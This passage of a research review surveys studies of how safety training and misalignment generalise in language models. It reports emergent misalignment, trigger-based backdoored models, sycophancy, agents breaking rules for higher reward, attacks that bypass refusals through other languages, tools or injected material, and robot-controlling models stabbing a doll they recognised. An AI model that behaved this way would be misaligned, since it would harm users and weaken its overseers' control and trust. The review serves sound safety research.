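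Cho and colleagues suspect that emergent misalignment arises because bad training reverses a direction that different kinds of value share, so a model trained to write bad code also behaves badly. Their own results don't fit this very well. Emergent misalignment spreads from bad code to moral conduct, but in their experiment moral worth influenced the other kinds of value and was hardly influenced by them.

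Some of the effect may occur even without bad examples. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser extent. The kind of drift that Hunter and colleagues measured could explain this.

### Learning the lesson without the spread

A developer would often like a model to learn a narrow behaviour without the wider change. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the usual training settings don't achieve this. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one topic and measured how often the models also did so on others. They then converted each rate to a position z on a normal curve, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For each pair of topics, the results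 lay close to a line,

z(other topic) = α + β × z(trained topic),

and the five models shared roughly the same line. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay mostly moved a model along it. The model spread the behaviour less only when it had also learned it less well.

Training only the last three layers lowered the slope β. Between medical and do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. For example, if α is −1 and a model gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions, it would give unsafe answers to 50% of do-it-yourself questions when β is 1, but only 31% when β is 0.5.

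Sycophancy spread across topics more fully than unsafe advice, which stayed partly tied to the topic it was trained on. Models that Mukherjee and colleagues trained to be sycophantic on legal or medical questions flattered users about as often on other topics, whichever layers were trained. This looks like a change in the models' general manner.

None of these studies tested whether a change of character can spread along a taught relation. Betley and colleagues also trained models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a certain trigger, and these could be a starting point for such a test. A researcher could teach one of these models, in separate documents, that an unfamiliar word means the same as the trigger, and use a second, unlinked word as a control. If only the first word set off the bad behaviour, neither resemblance nor a general shift in character could explain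 it.

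## Whether safety training reaches related requests and settings

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that teaches a language model new links between items, trains a safety response on one item and then tests the others. The evidence from safety training is therefore indirect. Researchers have trained models to refuse or hold back in one language, with one set of tools or in written conversation, and then tested them in a different language, set of tools or setting. Models mostly learn the links between these situations in pretraining, so nobody knows exactly which links a model has. The situations also resemble each other in many ways, and few of the experiments include a control situation that is just as similar to the training situation but not linked to it.

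### New tools

Models that work as agents use tools such as file systems and databases to carry out tasks. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only over several turns of a conversation. They trained a defence on 55 file-system tasks and tested it on 295 harmful tasks in eight other tool domains, including a database and a shopping site. The table gives the share of these 295 tasks in which the agent did the harm.

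| Model | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 6.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 6.8% |

The agents had not simply become timid, because the defence caused no unnecessary refusals on 50 harmless tasks, 30 of them in new domains.

Dai and colleagues, however, trained an added encoder rather than fine-tuning the model's own weights. The encoder reads the conversation and gives the model a short internal signal before each action. To get the training answers, they stated each harmful goal openly to the same model and kept its safe responses. They then trained the encoder to make the model give those responses in the longer conversations. The model could already refuse the open request, and the training in effect extended that refusal to a less obvious version of it.

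The training method made a large difference. Two other defences, built from the same 55 tasks, left the attack success rate in the new domains at 16–34% and 26–52%. The kind of threat also mattered. The new domains had different tools but the same general patterns of attack. On a test where the harmful instructions came from material the agent read rather than from the user, the defence lowered the success rate only from 20.7% to 13.1% for Qwen, from 17.1% to 11.8% for Ministral and from 4.1% to 3.5% for Gemma.

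### New rules and permissions

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, changed the model's weights directly. Shen used reinforcement learning to train a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks where breaking a stated rule, such as a limit on paid requests to an outside service, could earn a higher score. One copy learned from the score alone. For another copy,

reward = task score − 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point.

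The restraint carried over well to new wordings and new limits. In 288 attempts at new tasks, the copy trained with the penalty broke a rule and gained from it only once, compared with 10 times for the original model and 135 times for the copy trained on the score alone. When the rules allowed more requests, the copy trained with the penalty used the extra allowance in 94 of 96 attempts, so it had learned to act on the permission it was given, not just to make fewer requests.

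The next table shows where the transfer weakened. It gives the share of attempts in which the agent broke any rule, whether or not doing so raised its score.

| Test | Original model | Trained on score alone | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared limit, as in training | 27% | 75% | 8% |
| A separate limit for each account | 34% | 81% | 16% |
| Evidence that must be renewed when rules change | 33% | 47% | 11% |
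| The same, with permissions that also change | 58% | 55% | 44% |
| From reporting rules to spending limits | 63% | 74% | 63% |

Shen mostly compares the last two columns, which makes the transfer look broader than it is, because training on the score alone had usually made the model worse. Comparing with the original model better shows what the model learned from the penalty. In that comparison, the restraint transferred to the changing evidence rules but helped much less when permissions changed too.

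The last row comes from a separate pair of copies, which Shen trained only on repairing software and publishing honest test reports. The copy trained with the penalty broke no rules in 48 attempts at that task when its permissions were restricted. Its compliance did not extend to a different kind of rule. On new tasks with a spending limit, it broke the rules exactly as often as the original model. It profited from breaking them in 17 of 62 attempts, compared with 20 for the original, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

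### From one language to others

In ordinary safety training, a request and its translations come closest to forming an equivalence class. They mean the same thing, so a model should refuse all of them or none. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested this in 12 European languages in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They took two Llama models that other people had altered to stop them refusing, and trained them on pairs of answers, each with a refusal to prefer and a harmful answer to avoid.

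Safety training in English alone greatly reduced harmful answers in all 12 languages. On average, they fell from 59% to 2.5% of answers in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 68% to 5% in the 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so it had not learned to refuse everything.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained separate copies of the smaller model, each in one language. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for four of the languages.

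| Training language | Tested in English | Tested in Spanish | Tested in Polish | Tested in Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 53.9 |
| English | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Spanish | 6.6 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 23.8 |
| Polish | 12.0 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 19.6 |
| Latvian | 35.0 | 26.1 | 33.0 | 8.1 |

The transfer is asymmetric. English training removed 89% of the harmful answers in Latvian, while Latvian training removed only 53% of those in English. English training even removed slightly more of the harmful answers in Latvian than Latvian training did. The model probably learns more from examples in a language it knows well, whichever language the test uses. This asymmetry is not the reversal curse, because no copy of the model had to use a trained link backward.

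The refusals may have spread so easily because the models had already learned to refuse, and the training restored some of that behavior. This can't be the whole explanation, because the retrained model gave harmful answers to 6% of the Latvian requests, compared with 35% for the original Llama model.

English-only training also had an unwanted effect on the smaller model, which answered in the language of the question much less often. The rate fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, probably because the model had learned to refuse in English.

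Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough. Their results for the larger model support this. After English-only training, it still gave harmful answers to 14% of requests in Slovak and 20% in Slovenian. Training on all 12 languages cut both figures to 1.5% or less, although it used 12 times as many examples. But for the smaller model, English-only training did slightly better on average than training on all 12 languages.

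Other models vary just as much. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), after safety training only in widely used languages, Gemma 2 gave harmful answers 1.2% of the time on one multilingual test, while Qwen3 did so 5.9% of the time on the same test and 23.4% of the time on a second. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97% of harmful requests in every mixture of languages tested. A loss of refusals can also spread between languages. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), harmless fine-tuning in English, Chinese and Korean also lowered refusals in Swahili by about nine percentage points.

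Models are sometimes less safe in English than in other languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 combinations of models and settings in ten languages, and 22 of them failed most often in English. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22% of the English requests but only 12% of the Bengali ones. A model may look safe because it doesn't understand a request and gives no useful answer, but they found signs of this in only 2.2% of Grok's responses. *PowerBench* (2026) describes another example, Pan and Xu's finding that Chinese-made models refused more questions about Chinese politics when asked in Chinese than in English.

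To find where refusals fail to carry over, Zhang and colleagues estimated how likely a safe answer is from

safety of the model in that language − (difficulty of the request + difficulty of the language + extra difficulty of that request in that language).

The last term measures how much worse models handle a translation than the other terms would predict. It was often high for requests about physical harm, such as theft and weapons. Translation quality explained only about 1% of its variation, though a few very high values came from serious mistranslations. The method can show where transfer fails, but not whether the model failed to recognise the request.

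Translation is only one way to restate a request. Li, Sovrano and colleagues found in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) that, for restated requests more generally, a model's safety training can carry over less well than its understanding does.

### From conversation to a robot

The clearest failure to transfer is in robot control. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on five tasks for a two-armed robot. One instruction was to put a can on a burner, and the can held compressed air. The table gives the share of simulated trials or written requests that the models refused on safety grounds.

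| The model's task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Write instructions for a user | 73% |
| Write a plan as the robot's controller | 84% |
| Write code that moves the robot | 25% |
| Move the grippers, guided by camera images | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects | 18% |

On a real robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials that had them move the grippers. Three of the six refused 41% of 252 trials that had them control the joints directly.

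The second and last rows are the best comparison, because in both the model had the same list of objects and knew it was controlling a robot. For the can, the models refused 51 of 70 requests for a plan but never refused in the trials where they moved the grippers. Poor visual recognition therefore cannot explain the whole drop in refusals. The exact percentages are less reliable, since there were only five jobs, each with a single wording.

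In the transcripts from the real robot, Sun and colleagues found that models most often failed by misidentifying the object. In other trials, the model named the object correctly but did not work out what would happen. Models went along with the burner job in 174 real-robot runs and did not mention pressure, fire or an explosion in any of them, although the same models mention these dangers in text.

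GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. It refused every written version of the task when it had the list of objects. When it controlled the real robot, it recognised the doll in three trials and stabbed it anyway. The change in behaviour is striking, although refusing is not obviously the right response, since stabbing a doll does no real harm.

### Refusing what is harmful and what is unknown

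Models also refuse questions they cannot answer, such as a request for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, and these refusals look much like safety refusals. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tested whether the two kinds of refusal have a common basis inside the model. They wrote 213 sets of four similar questions. Each set has one question the model should refuse as harmful, one it should refuse because it can't know the answer, and an answerable version of each.

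Son and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. One probe learned to tell harmful questions from their answerable versions, and another learned to tell unknowable questions from theirs. They tested each probe on both kinds of question in six models, at the layer where the internal changes for the two refusals were most alike. A probe that guessed at random would score 0.50.

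| Probe trained on | Tested on harmful questions | Tested on unknowable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions | 0.82–0.86 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Unknowable questions | 0.58–0.63 | 0.95–0.96 |

The probe for harmful questions worked about as well on unknowable ones. The probe for unknowable questions was nearly perfect on those but not much better than chance on harmful ones. Son and colleagues conclude that the signal for safety refusals contains more of what the two kinds of refusal have in common.

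A simpler possibility is that the probe for unknowable questions relied on their mentions of invented people, documents and the like, which may leave an obvious trace in the model's internal state. Such a probe would score very well on unknowable questions, but the trace would be missing from harmful ones. The probe for harmful questions had no such shortcut, so it may have had to rely on the general signs of a coming refusal.

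Probes can show that a model's internal state contains certain information, and that a boundary learned from one kind of question also separates another, but not that this information affects the model's answer. These results also don't show that training a model to refuse harmful requests would make it admit ignorance more often. Testing this would take a training experiment in each direction. There is some reason to expect an effect, because both kinds of question lead to the same response, much as two signals led to the same large circle in the pigeons' acquired equivalence.

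### A missed relation or a missing response

When a trained refusal fails to appear, the model may not have connected the new request with those it learned to refuse, or it may have made the connection and still not refused. If the request is in a different language, more general training in that language might help in the first case, while in the second the model may need more safety training in that language. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* names both causes and notes that its experiments cannot separate them.

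Some of the evidence suggests that models miss the relation between a request in English and the same request in another language. *TukaBench* (2026) found that models gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers in African languages than in English, even to harmless requests, so they evidently had trouble understanding the requests. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that a model's internal signal for refusal in English carried over almost fully to one fairly well-covered language but only partly to two with much less training text. In those two languages, the model's internal states also separated harmful from harmless requests much less clearly.

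Other evidence suggests that models may recognize harmful requests in other languages but fail to refuse them. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a model's internal signals for harm in English and several Indian languages had a cosine similarity of 0.90, but the model still refused unevenly across languages. The internal change that accompanied a refusal was almost unrelated to the signal for harm and came mainly in later layers. *PowerBench* cites a study of four open models with a similar result for four African languages. The models seemed to represent what the harmful requests meant, but this information did not seem to reach the mechanism that produces refusals in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also found that refusals in African languages lay largely outside the internal direction that carries English refusals.

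These findings are compatible, since they come from different models and languages. In the robot trials, the can on the burner was probably a missed relation, and the recognised doll was probably a missing response. A probe may detect a signal for harm that is too weak for the model to use, so internal measurements alone will not show which problem a given model has.

A better test would measure the relation and the response separately, for the same items. Suppose a developer teaches a model the names of 100 invented medicines and trains an alcohol warning on each brand name. In one set of conversations, the developer asks which brand each stock code refers to. In another, the developer asks about taking the medicine, using only the code. The result might be:

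| | Model warns | Model does not warn |
|---|---|---|
| **Identifies the brand** | 30 | 10 |
| **Does not identify it** | 3 | 57 |

The model warns about only 33 of the medicines, but it warns about 75% of those it can identify, so most of the failures would come from missing links between the names. If it identified 90 medicines and still warned about only 33, missing links would not be the main problem. The conversations have to be separate because asking about the brand first could prompt the model to make a connection it would otherwise miss.

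As with the packing list, a model may have learned the link and still not use it unprompted. The developer can check for this by stating the link in the prompt.

| Identifies the brand when asked | Warns when the prompt states the link | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The model lacks the link or cannot recall it |
| Yes | Yes | The model has the link but does not use it unprompted |
| Yes | No | The warning does not follow from the link |

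Written reasoning could help with the problem in the middle row. The test needs a control, because mentioning Brelvane in the prompt might be enough to trigger the warning. The developer could tell the model that a different code refers to Brelvane and then ask about KT-4471. If the warning became as common as in the original test, the name alone would be responsible.

Sun and colleagues' list of objects was a partial version of this test. The list stated what the can contained, but not that the can might burst when heated. Adding that fact would help show whether the models had missed the danger or had recognised it and carried on.
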